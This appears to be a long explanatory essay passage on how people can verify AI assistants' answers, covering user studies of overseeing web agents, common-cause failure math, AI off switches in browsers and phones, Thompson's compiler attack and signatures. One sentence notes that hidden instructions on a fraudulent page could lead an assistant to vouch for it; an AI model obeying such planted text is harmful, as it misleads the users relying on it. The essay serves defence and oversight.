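Opening the source helps only if the reader then finds the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies in which people tried to find errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that visits websites and displays a log of its steps with screenshots.

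In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people realized the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

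Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and some read the log only if something seemed wrong. This misses errors that look plausible. One participant did read the log of a pizza order and believed its record of three items in the shopping cart, but the cart contained two. Another saw that the agent was not on the official website, said that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the result anyway.

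The second study tested shorter displays. Participants saw a finished answer alongside a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with citations, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each display was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to task difficulty.

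People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. But an agent can choose a sensible step and carry it out badly. In an earlier recipe task, for example, the agent often reached the right web page but didn't scroll down to the recipes it needed.

One participant complained instead about citations, saying "We can only validate by the path they go through". A citation lets the reader check whether the agent reported a page correctly, but not whether it chose the right page. If the agent opened last year's boil-water notice, its citation leads the resident to the same notice, which will match what the agent reported.

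Participants also worried that the agent took some of its information from AI-generated summaries on search pages, in which case its source was another model's answer.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged answers from a GPT-5 agent, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they averaged 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall, they judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size.

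The published percentages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly because participants did better on right answers, two of which they had rejected with the old display. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect the checklist's green check marks contributed to this increase. The marks reflected the agent's own account, so an item could get one even if the agent had failed to do it.

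People tended to check what was easiest to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text. They found it much harder to judge whether the agent had searched thoroughly. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

These tasks were difficult, chosen because a single screenshot couldn't settle them, and in the third study participants had about five minutes for each. Reading one public notice is easier. But these participants were used to agents and knew their job was to judge the answer. They could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

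### When two checks fail together

The resident may check and find that the second answer agrees with the first. This should reassure her less if both answers could be wrong for the same reason.

Engineers face this problem when they install backup equipment. If a hospital keeps both of its emergency generators in the basement, one flood can stop both. This is a common-cause failure, in which two checks fail at once because both depend on the same component. The beta-factor model gives a simple estimate of how much such failures matter.

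Each check fails with probability p. A fraction of those failures, β (the Greek letter beta), comes from causes that affect both checks. This divides p into two parts. The common part, βp, makes both checks fail together. The remaining part, (1 − β)p, affects each check separately, so both fail this way only if two unrelated failures coincide. The probability of that is the remaining part multiplied by itself. Adding the two gives:

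Probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each check is wrong 5% of the time (p = 0.05) and β = 0.5. The common part is then 0.025 and the separate part is 0.025² = 0.000625, for a total of about 2.6%.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both checks fail | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 51% |
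| 1 | 5% | 100% |

These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any assistant. A small overlap in the causes of failure can undo much of the benefit of a second check. With no common causes, both checks fail once in 400 cases. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the risk nearly triples, and if all of them do (β = 1), the second check adds nothing.

Dependence between the checks still matters as assistants improve. If p falls from 5% to 2.5%, the chance that both fail drops to a quarter of its earlier value when the checks are independent, but only to about half when β is 0.5.

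The formula counts every double failure equally, but some are easier to notice than others. If two assistants make unrelated mistakes, one may tell the resident to boil the water for one minute and the other for ten, so she can see that at least one is wrong. Mistakes with a common cause are more likely to match, and when they do, she sees no sign of a problem.

The formula also assumes that she checks every answer. If she checks only one in ten, even a fully independent check leaves her with a wrong answer about 4.5% of the time, barely better than the original 5%. For someone who rarely opens a source, checking more often would help more than finding a more independent check.

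### Three ways of checking the same answer

Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures. The resident has no such records for the assistants on her phone, but she can ask which causes of error two checks share. The table compares three checks she might make. Its entries follow from how these products work and are not test results.

| Why the first answer was wrong | Ask the same assistant again | Ask another company's assistant, built on a related model | Read the city's page on the same device |
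|---|---|---|---|
| The model happened to pick the wrong words | Often corrects it | Often corrects it | Corrects it |
| The software lost the map when it captured the page | Usually repeats it | May correct it | Corrects it |
| The search put last year's notice first | Usually repeats it | May repeat it | Corrects it if she types the address |
| The model learned a wrong fact in training | Usually repeats it | Often repeats it | Corrects it |
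| Something on the device altered the page | May repeat it | May repeat it | Repeats it |
| The city made a mistake | Usually repeats it | Usually repeats it | Repeats it |

**Asking the same assistant again** is the weakest of the three. A second attempt can correct an unlucky choice of words, so β is below 1, but the assistant will probably capture the page the same way and find the same search results. If she asks in the same conversation, the model's input also includes its earlier answer. A new conversation avoids this unless the assistant carries over memories from the old one. She should also avoid asking "Is one minute right?", since Xiao and Yu found that a wrong suggestion from the user made some models much less accurate.

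**Asking a different company's assistant** removes more of the shared causes of error, but outsiders can't easily tell how many. Two brands can rely on related models, as Siri and Gemini do because Apple used Google's technology to develop its own models. A wrong fact or a bias from the original training could then appear in both.

Still, two products that share a model family can differ. One company may use a smaller or older version of the model, or train it further. Each company writes its own system prompt, chooses a search service and decides how to capture a page. In the Harbor Road example, a second assistant with exactly the same model could have detected the red streets if its software had sent a screenshot of the map.

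Assistants from different model families can also make the same mistake. In May 2025, someone who asked ChatGPT and Gemini who the pope was could have received the same outdated answer from both. Marchal and colleagues expect that agents trained on overlapping data for similar goals may come to gather information and judge evidence in the same ways. The 12 models that Song and colleagues tested already show some sign of this, since they largely preferred the same websites as sources.

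The resident might therefore gain more from changing how the second assistant finds its information than from choosing a different brand. If the first assistant searched the web, she could open the city's page herself and ask the second assistant about that page. An error in the search could then no longer mislead both assistants, although both could still misread the notice.

**Reading the original on the same device** removes the model from the check, as long as the browser displays the page unaltered. A mistake in the assistant's summary doesn't change the city's text beside it. The two still share the device, the operating system and usually the browser, so malware, a faulty extension or deliberate tampering could affect both.

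The beta-factor formula doesn't quite fit this case, because it is meant for checks that are equally likely to fail. Suppose instead that the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, the resident misreads the notice 2% of the time, and a device fault makes both checks fail in 0.1% of cases. Separate errors coincide in about another 0.1% of cases (5% of 2%), so both checks fail about 0.2% of the time. These numbers are also invented, but they show why reading the original can be a good check even on a device with an assistant built in.

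A less careful reader gains much less from checking. Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. If the resident did no better, she would miss 46% of the assistant's errors and accept a wrong answer about 2.3% of the time. This is close to the figure for two checks that share half their failures.

If she follows the assistant's citation, she relies on its choice of page and can repeat its mistake even if she reads every word correctly. Typing the city's address herself makes her choice of page independent of the assistant's. Noting the street list and the boiling time before rereading the assistant's answer also helps, because someone who has just read "one minute" may look only for confirmation.

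A second website isn't necessarily an independent check, since one site may have copied the other. Marchal and colleagues describe an agent that reads a fictional story on social media about a company's collapse and includes it in a market report, which other AI systems then repeat. Somebody who looked up the rumor could find several accounts that all go back to one invented post. Marchal and colleagues also warn that agents could produce content that only appears to come from several independent sources.

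### When an assistant is the better check

Reading a source directly doesn't protect people if the source is wrong or dishonest. A fraudster could copy the city's website at a similar address and ask residents to pay for an "emergency water test". An assistant that compared the address with the one on the county's website could warn them.

Marchal and colleagues call this role an "epistemic backstop", a defense against manipulation and deception. They imagine agents that flag false claims or faulty reasoning in political speech as people encounter it. An agent could also explain a doctor's, lawyer's or financial adviser's jargon, look for conflicts of interest and suggest questions to ask. In each case, the person would otherwise have to rely on the party whose claims she wants to check.

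According to the Reuters Institute, about a third of people who use chatbots for news already ask them to evaluate news sources, for example by judging how reliable an outlet is. This use ranks somewhat higher in places with less press freedom or less trust in news, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, where readers may have good reason to doubt the original source.

Such a check works if the assistant's errors have different causes from the source's. An assistant that reads only the fraudster's page has nothing to compare it with, and hidden instructions on the page could even make it say the site is legitimate. The assistant needs information from somewhere else, such as an official directory, and a model that the fraudster can't easily manipulate. Marchal and colleagues similarly expect the benefit only from agents with a solid factual basis. Their paper presents arguments and proposals, so it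 doesn't show how often current assistants would catch a deceptive page.

One of their proposals is a "verifier" agent that decides between two trustworthy agents when they disagree, using records of how each reached its answer. This would help when the agents make unrelated mistakes. But a common cause often leads both agents to the same wrong answer, and then nobody would call the verifier. If the verifier learned from the same data, it might also repeat the error.

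Another proposal would address this weakness more directly by having libraries, universities and cultural organizations maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people had checked. Assistants could compare claims against these collections, though they would work better for established facts than for a notice the city posted an hour ago.

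As assistants become more useful for checking, people may get less practice at judging sources themselves. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI is becoming part of how people think and should no longer be treated as only an external tool. They worry about "cognitive surrender", in which people let AI decide what is true without reflecting on it.

They are mainly concerned with source monitoring, the mental process of remembering and evaluating where information came from. It lets people discount a claim from an unreliable speaker or notice that two reports have the same origin. When an assistant searches, filters, combines and presents information in one place, people have fewer occasions to monitor sources. The resident may remember the boiling time but not whether it came from the city, the CDC or the assistant.

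Gutoreva and colleagues accept that people have relied on outside aids for thinking since the invention of writing, and that losing one skill has often made room for another. They think the danger is delegating without any structure that keeps people involved in judging the result. They suggest that AI systems should have to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources.

Their paper presents an argument without measuring whether anyone's judgment has declined. Marchal and colleagues, who share the concern, note that such effects may take years to appear. The agent studies can't settle the question either, though one participant admitted to being able to "shut [their] brain off when using these systems".

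An assistant's design could reduce the risk, but asking it for justification may not help much on its own. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants trusted a wrong answer simply because it came with evidence. They found the list of assumptions and a display of what the agent had failed to find more useful. An assistant that reported "map not readable, affected streets unknown" would give the resident of Harbor Road a reason to open the notice and tell her what to look for.

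## Ways to reach a source without AI, and what each guarantees

A resident who wants to read the city's notice for herself can close the assistant's panel, or she can leave her phone at home and walk to city hall. Several other routes lie between these two. Each removes some of an AI's powers to select, rewrite, withhold or act on the notice, and leaves her trusting someone or something else. The table ranks the routes from weakest to strongest.

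| Route | What AI can no longer do | What she still has to trust | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the page without calling the assistant | Rewrite or shorten the page at her request | The browser, the operating system and any feature that runs unasked | Almost none |
| Switch AI features off | Summarize, suggest or act through the features the switch covers | That the switch works and that updates leave it alone | Searching through settings, again after updates; sometimes losing translation |
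| Use a browser without an assistant | Rewrite or act from inside the browser | The browser's maker, the operating system and the search engine | Moving bookmarks and passwords |
| Use a separate device without an assistant | Read or change the page from the operating system | The second device's maker and the website | A second device to buy and keep updated |
| Check a digitally signed copy | Change the text without breaking the signature | The signer, the signer's key and the software that checks it | Some skill, and few notices have a signature |
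| Use print, broadcast or a visit | Come between her and the source on her own devices | The people who print, broadcast or answer | Time, and information that may be old |

The order is only a rule of thumb, because the device matters too. Checking a signature on a tampered phone gives less assurance than reading an unsigned page on a clean laptop.

### Reading the page and ignoring the assistant

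For most questions, the route with the weakest guarantee is good enough. Chrome, Edge and Comet normally show the page unaltered, so a resident who types the city's web address and reads the notice avoids all the summary errors that Xia and colleagues counted.

Some AI features run even when the user ignores the assistant, such as notification summaries and the AI answer above search results. According to Consumer Reports, Google doesn't let people turn off AI Overviews entirely. Windows Central's *Microsoft admits people don't want AI in search* reports that Microsoft has released tools for turning AI off in its search engine, Bing. Typing a source's full address avoids the AI answer on either search engine because it skips the results page.

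### Off switches in current products

Firefox has the simplest switch, a setting called "Block AI enhancements." Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* announced it for version 148 of the desktop browser, which came out on February 24, 2026. The setting blocks the chatbot sidebar, key points in link previews, suggestions for grouping tabs, automatic image descriptions in PDFs, and page translation, as well as AI features that Mozilla adds later. Users who need translation can turn just that feature back on.

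According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, the switch does not affect older kinds of machine learning that rank or personalize, the websites people visit, their search engine, or extensions that use an outside AI service. With the switch on, a Google search in Firefox can still produce an AI Overview. In *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, from September 2026, Mozilla promotes the switch alongside Smart Window, an optional assistant that can use open tabs and browsing history with the user's permission.

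Chrome's AI controls are in several places. Dinsan (2026), in *How to disable the Gemini side panel in Google Chrome*, advises turning off everything under "Gemini in Chrome" in the settings, including page content sharing. Unpinning the Gemini button isn't enough, and people need to check each computer separately. Removing Google's AI Mode entry from the address bar requires experimental settings called flags, according to Chrome Story's *How to Turn Off AI Mode in Chrome’s Address Bar* (2026), and doesn't affect the Gemini panel or the AI Mode button on the new tab page.

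Chrome may also keep a language model on the computer. The computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that the browser had downloaded Gemini Nano, a small Google model, without asking him. A reporter found the same file on a Mac, according to Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. Google replied that users have been able to disable and remove the model in Chrome's settings since February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Chrome accused of downloading 4GB AI file without user* (2026).

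Chrome uses the file for features such as writing help and scam detection. Its presence isn't evidence that an AI has been reading or rewriting pages, and Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026) points out that a model on the computer can process requests without sending them to the cloud. Removing the file also means losing these features, and scam detection might be what warns the resident that she has opened a fake copy of the city's website.

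Edge has no single switch for turning off AI. Pureinfotech's *Firefox makes turning off AI easy, something Edge doesn’t yet* found the controls on four settings pages and reported that some features could only be partly disabled. Neowin's *Microsoft is killing Copilot Mode in Edge* reports that Microsoft is retiring Copilot Mode but keeping the AI features, including a memory of the user's browsing history. In October 2026, a test version of Edge gained a switch for AI that runs on the computer, but Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI*, noted that it was unclear what the switch turned off.

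Windows users can usually uninstall the Copilot app like any other program. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site, some systems integrate Copilot more deeply, so users can turn it off but not remove it. Employers can remove the app through a separate policy, but according to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026), it works only if the computer also has Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user didn't install the Copilot app, and nobody has opened the app for 28 days. Tom's Hardware's *Admins finally get the power to uninstall Microsoft Copilot on Windows 11* notes that the last condition is hard to meet because the app starts by default when someone logs in.

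Unlike Mozilla, Apple has moved away from a single switch. Engadget's *How to disable or restrict your iPhone's Apple Intelligence features* describes 13 separate settings that replace it in iOS 27. For someone who mainly wants to read the original words, the important settings are those for summaries of notifications, messages and emails, and for Siri and Writing Tools, which can also summarize text. The Writing Tools setting is under Screen Time, where few people would look for it.

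Engadget's *Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?* explains that users currently have to enable Siri AI and join a waitlist, partly because Apple wants to avoid overloading its servers. An iPhone owner who does nothing therefore doesn't have the new Siri, though other AI features may be active. HotHardware's *Apple Releases iOS 27 And macOS 27 Golden Gate* advises people who want no AI to stay on the latest 26 release. That works for a while, but an old operating system eventually stops getting security fixes. This makes it more vulnerable to malware, which can change a page more than an AI summary feature can.

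### Whether updates turn features back on

The clearest case of an update reversing a user's choice dates from February 2025. MacRumors' *Apple's Latest Updates Re-Enable Apple Intelligence on Some Devices* (2025) describes a test on four devices with Apple Intelligence turned off. The update turned it back on on a Mac mini but left it off on two iPhones and an iPad. Only the Mac had shown an Apple Intelligence welcome screen, which lacked the usual option to set the feature up later. heise online's *iOS 18.3.1 and macOS 15.3.1* reports that the site's editors also saw the reactivation on their own devices, with "Continue" as the only button.

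Chrome Story warns that a major Chrome update can reset or rename the flags that hide AI Mode. Hanff found that Chrome downloaded its model again after he deleted the file, but *Chrome’s AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* explains that this can happen while the AI features are still on, and deleting the file does not switch them off.

Windows Central's *Microsoft fixes a Windows 11 bug that removed Copilot* mentions many complaints that Copilot came back after people removed it, but does not test those claims. Microsoft can also add an assistant where there was none. Microsoft (2025) told business customers that it would install the Microsoft 365 Copilot app automatically on computers with its office programs unless an administrator opted out. The rollout took place in June and July 2026 and excluded the European Economic Area.

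Mozilla promises that Firefox updates will preserve users' AI choices. With every product, including Firefox, it makes sense to check the settings after an update and to be suspicious of a welcome screen with only one button.

### Browsers that leave the assistant out

A browser without an assistant has none that could be switched back on. Vivaldi, which makes the browser of the same name, has promised not to add a chatbot, summarizer or form-filling tool that uses a language model. Its chief executive, Jon von Tetzchner, argues that assistants turn the joy of exploring the web into "inactive spectatorship".

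Vivaldi's promise lasts only "until more rigorous ways to do those things are available", and the company says it will use AI that meets its standards on privacy and intellectual property. The promise is also good marketing for a small competitor to Chrome, but it is public and specific, so users would notice if a chatbot appeared. Vivaldi builds its browser on Chromium, so it relies on code that Google largely writes.

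Choosing Vivaldi affects only the browser. The city can still put a chatbot on its website, Google can answer a search with an AI overview, and an assistant in the operating system may be able to read the screen.

### Apps that block screen capture

An app can ask the operating system to exclude its window from screenshots, as Signal does on Windows to keep conversations out of Recall. Brave, a browser that has its own assistant, announced in July 2025 that it would mark every tab as private so that Recall would skip them.

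Signal warned that its blocking setting could interfere with screen readers and magnifiers, and it lets people who need those tools turn it off. The setting also covers only the user's own computer. If the resident's neighbor has disabled it on his, his computer may still save their messages.

For someone checking a source, capture blocking helps with privacy more than accuracy. It keeps a screenshot-based assistant from reading a message, but doesn't prove that the words on the screen are the sender's. It also works only because Windows enforces it, so Signal depends on Microsoft's operating system to keep messages away from Microsoft's own feature.

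### Why an off switch is itself a claim

Someone who turns off any AI feature has to rely on the same software to carry out the change. She can see that a button has disappeared, but not whether a program in the background has stopped reading pages.

Outsiders can test part of this. In *Thin Line*, Quabeck (2026) set out to investigate Firefox's switch with Wireshark, a program that records network traffic, and decrypted the traffic to read it. This kind of test can detect a browser sending a page to an AI company, but not a model that runs entirely on the computer and sends nothing.

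Even reading the program's source code can fail as a test. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His attack used a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson first altered a compiler so that it recognized the Unix login program and added a secret password while compiling it. The login program's source code was unchanged, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have found the alteration.

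He therefore added a second alteration. A compiler is also a program, and programmers use the existing version to compile the next one. Thompson's compiler recognized its own source code and inserted both alterations into the new copy. He could then delete them from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the tampered compiler got another tampered compiler, and reading the source would not reveal the tampering.

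Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick could work at lower levels, down to the instructions built into the hardware, where it would be even harder to find.

So the resident's browser could still read her pages with the AI switch off, even if nothing in its published code made it do so. Something similar happened to ordinary apps in 2015, when attackers circulated altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. Developers who used them unknowingly put malicious code into apps that reached the App Store. The altered tool didn't reproduce itself as Thompson's did.

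There is no public evidence that anyone has hidden an AI feature in a browser this way, and a company would have little need to. It could more easily word a switch vaguely, as Edge's test version seems to do, or show a welcome screen with only one button. The resident is unlikely to meet Thompson's attack, but it shows how much users have to take on trust.

### Checking software without trusting its maker

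Thompson's argument has several good replies, and each removes part of the problem.

Open source code lets outsiders check whether a setting really turns off AI. In Firefox's code, for example, they can trace the setting to the features it disables. They can't do this for Copilot or Siri, and they can only inspect part of Chrome, because Google adds private code to the open source Chromium. A programmer reading the code can also confirm that a browser never calls a language model, which is much easier than establishing what a model will do when called.

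But most people download a finished program, and the company might have built it from different code. Reproducible builds let outsiders check. Developers remove everything that makes two builds of the same code differ, such as the time of compilation, so that anyone who compiles the published code gets the same file. If several unrelated groups build it and their files match the official download, the company has added nothing to the published code. The Tor Project builds its browser, a privacy-focused version of Firefox, this way.

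But if all those groups used the same tampered compiler, their files would match and all contain the attack. David Wheeler worked out a test for this, which he called diverse double-compiling and described in full in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. Suppose the suspect compiler is A and an unrelated compiler is B.

1. Compile A's published source code with B. The result should behave as A's source code specifies, although its instructions will differ from A's because B arranges them differently.
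2. Use this new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the final file with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source, the two files should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way produced both from the same source. If A contains Thompson's attack, they will differ, because the attack was in A's file but not in its source. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that doesn't produce the same output every time.

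B could contain a different attack, as long as it doesn't tamper with A's source code in the same way. Wheeler applied the test to several compilers, including the widely used GNU C compiler, and it exposed one that contained a deliberately planted version of the attack.

The resident will never do this herself, but she benefits if someone else does and publishes the result. The test covers the compiler but not the hardware, and nobody outside Apple or Microsoft can run it on software whose source code those companies keep secret.

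### A separate device and a trusted path

The trusted path, an older idea from security engineering, addresses the display directly. It is a channel between the user and the trusted core of the system that other programs can't imitate or alter. The US Department of Defense required highly secure computers to have one in its evaluation criteria of the 1980s, known as the Orange Book.

A familiar example is Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which Windows handles itself and doesn't let ordinary programs intercept. If a malicious program draws a fake login screen to steal a password, pressing these keys brings up the real one. Cryptocurrency hardware wallets similarly show a payment's amount and recipient on their own screen, so malware on the computer can't hide a change to either.

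A trusted path protects the user from programs outside the trusted core. It helps less against an assistant built in by the operating system's maker, because the same company controls the core and decides what the assistant may read and display. A user who wants a channel that the assistant can't read or alter needs a device without an assistant.

An older iPhone is one option. According to Engadget's report on the waitlist, iOS 27 runs on models back to the iPhone 11, but Apple Intelligence needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro. A secondhand iPhone 14 can run the current system without Apple's AI summaries, provided its owner doesn't install another company's assistant. A basic Linux laptop with Firefox or Vivaldi would share even less with the owner's main phone.

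The second device can be imperfect, as long as she opens the city's page on both and compares the date, the street list and the boiling time. As in Wheeler's test, either device might be faulty, but the same false text would appear on both only if something had altered both in the same way. That is less likely with a laptop that runs different software from a different company, whether it's hers or a neighbor's, than with a second iPhone.

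The two copies may differ for a harmless reason, such as a phone layout that hides part of the page. Even if they match, an intruder could have altered the page on the city's server, because both copies come from there.

### What digital signatures and content credentials prove

A digital signature stays attached to a file. To sign a notice, the city's software computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one letter. It then uses the city's private key to turn the hash into a signature. The resident's software computes the hash again and uses the city's public key to check that the signature matches it.

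A signature lets the resident check a copy of the notice that a neighbor forwarded to her, no matter how many people or programs handled the file on the way. TLS can't do this because it protects a page only in transit. If an assistant shortens the notice, the city's signature won't match the shortened version, because it is a new text.

A valid signature proves that someone with the city's private key signed exactly these words, but not that they are true or current. Last year's notice would still pass the check, so she has to read the date. She also needs the city's real public key, since a fraudster can sign a false notice with his own private key.

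Content credentials extend the idea to a file's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021 by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others, maintains the standard. A camera or editing program attaches a record that can include the file's creation time, its edits and whether AI generated any of it. A hash ties the record to the content, and a signature protects both. People use the standard mostly for images, video and audio, though it also covers documents such as PDFs.

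The record shows who vouches for this history and whether the file has changed since they signed it. The history may still be false if the signer lied or the photo shows a staged scene. A missing record means very little, because most files never had one and many websites remove it from uploaded images.

Neither method helps if the software that checks the signature is compromised. It could verify the signature on the genuine notice and then display "one minute" where the city wrote "five". The resident would see a green check mark beside a false instruction, and she would probably trust it more than an unsigned page. A signature protects her best when she checks it on a device unrelated to the one she doubts.

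### Print, broadcast and people

A paper notice on her door works as a trusted path that doesn't pass through any of her devices. No update can change it after printing, and everyone on the street can compare copies. A radio announcement has similar strengths, and thousands of people hear the same words at once.

Paper is slow, though, and a leaflet about Atlanta's downtown advisory would have been out of date by the next morning. Leaflets are also easy to forge. Broadcasts are quicker, but a presenter has to shorten the notice and may not list the streets, so the listener depends on a person's summary instead of a model's.

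Visiting city hall lets her ask questions, such as whether her street is on the red list. But the employee might look up the answer with an AI assistant without her knowing. She can avoid this by asking to see the notice itself. She also needs transport and free time while the office is open, so a visit is a poor way to find out whether the water is safe to drink tonight. It makes more sense for a property record or a court file, where the answer won't change within hours and a mistake could be expensive.

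### When the source itself was written with AI

None of these routes avoids AI that the source used before publishing. If a city employee asked a chatbot to draft the notice, the chatbot's sentences would appear on the website, in the signed copy and in the leaflet.

AI use is already common in official writing. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by late 2024 language models had written or modified nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% of the text in corporate ones. These estimates are based on changes in word use across large collections of text, so they can't show whether a particular notice involved AI.

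A notice that the city drafted with AI still differs from an assistant's summary of it, because the city published the text as its own instruction and everyone receives the same version. The water system also keeps its legal duty to warn people properly, whichever tool its staff used. If an employee who knows the water system read the draft carefully, the notice may be clearer than one written in a hurry without AI.

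If nobody read the model's draft carefully, an error in it becomes the official instruction, and comparing devices or checking signatures will only confirm that the city published the notice. To catch the error, the resident needs information that didn't come from the draft. She could phone the number on the notice and ask what the laboratory found, or compare the instruction with the state drinking water agency's advice for that contaminant. Either check could reveal, for example, that the notice wrongly tells people to boil water that contains fuel.
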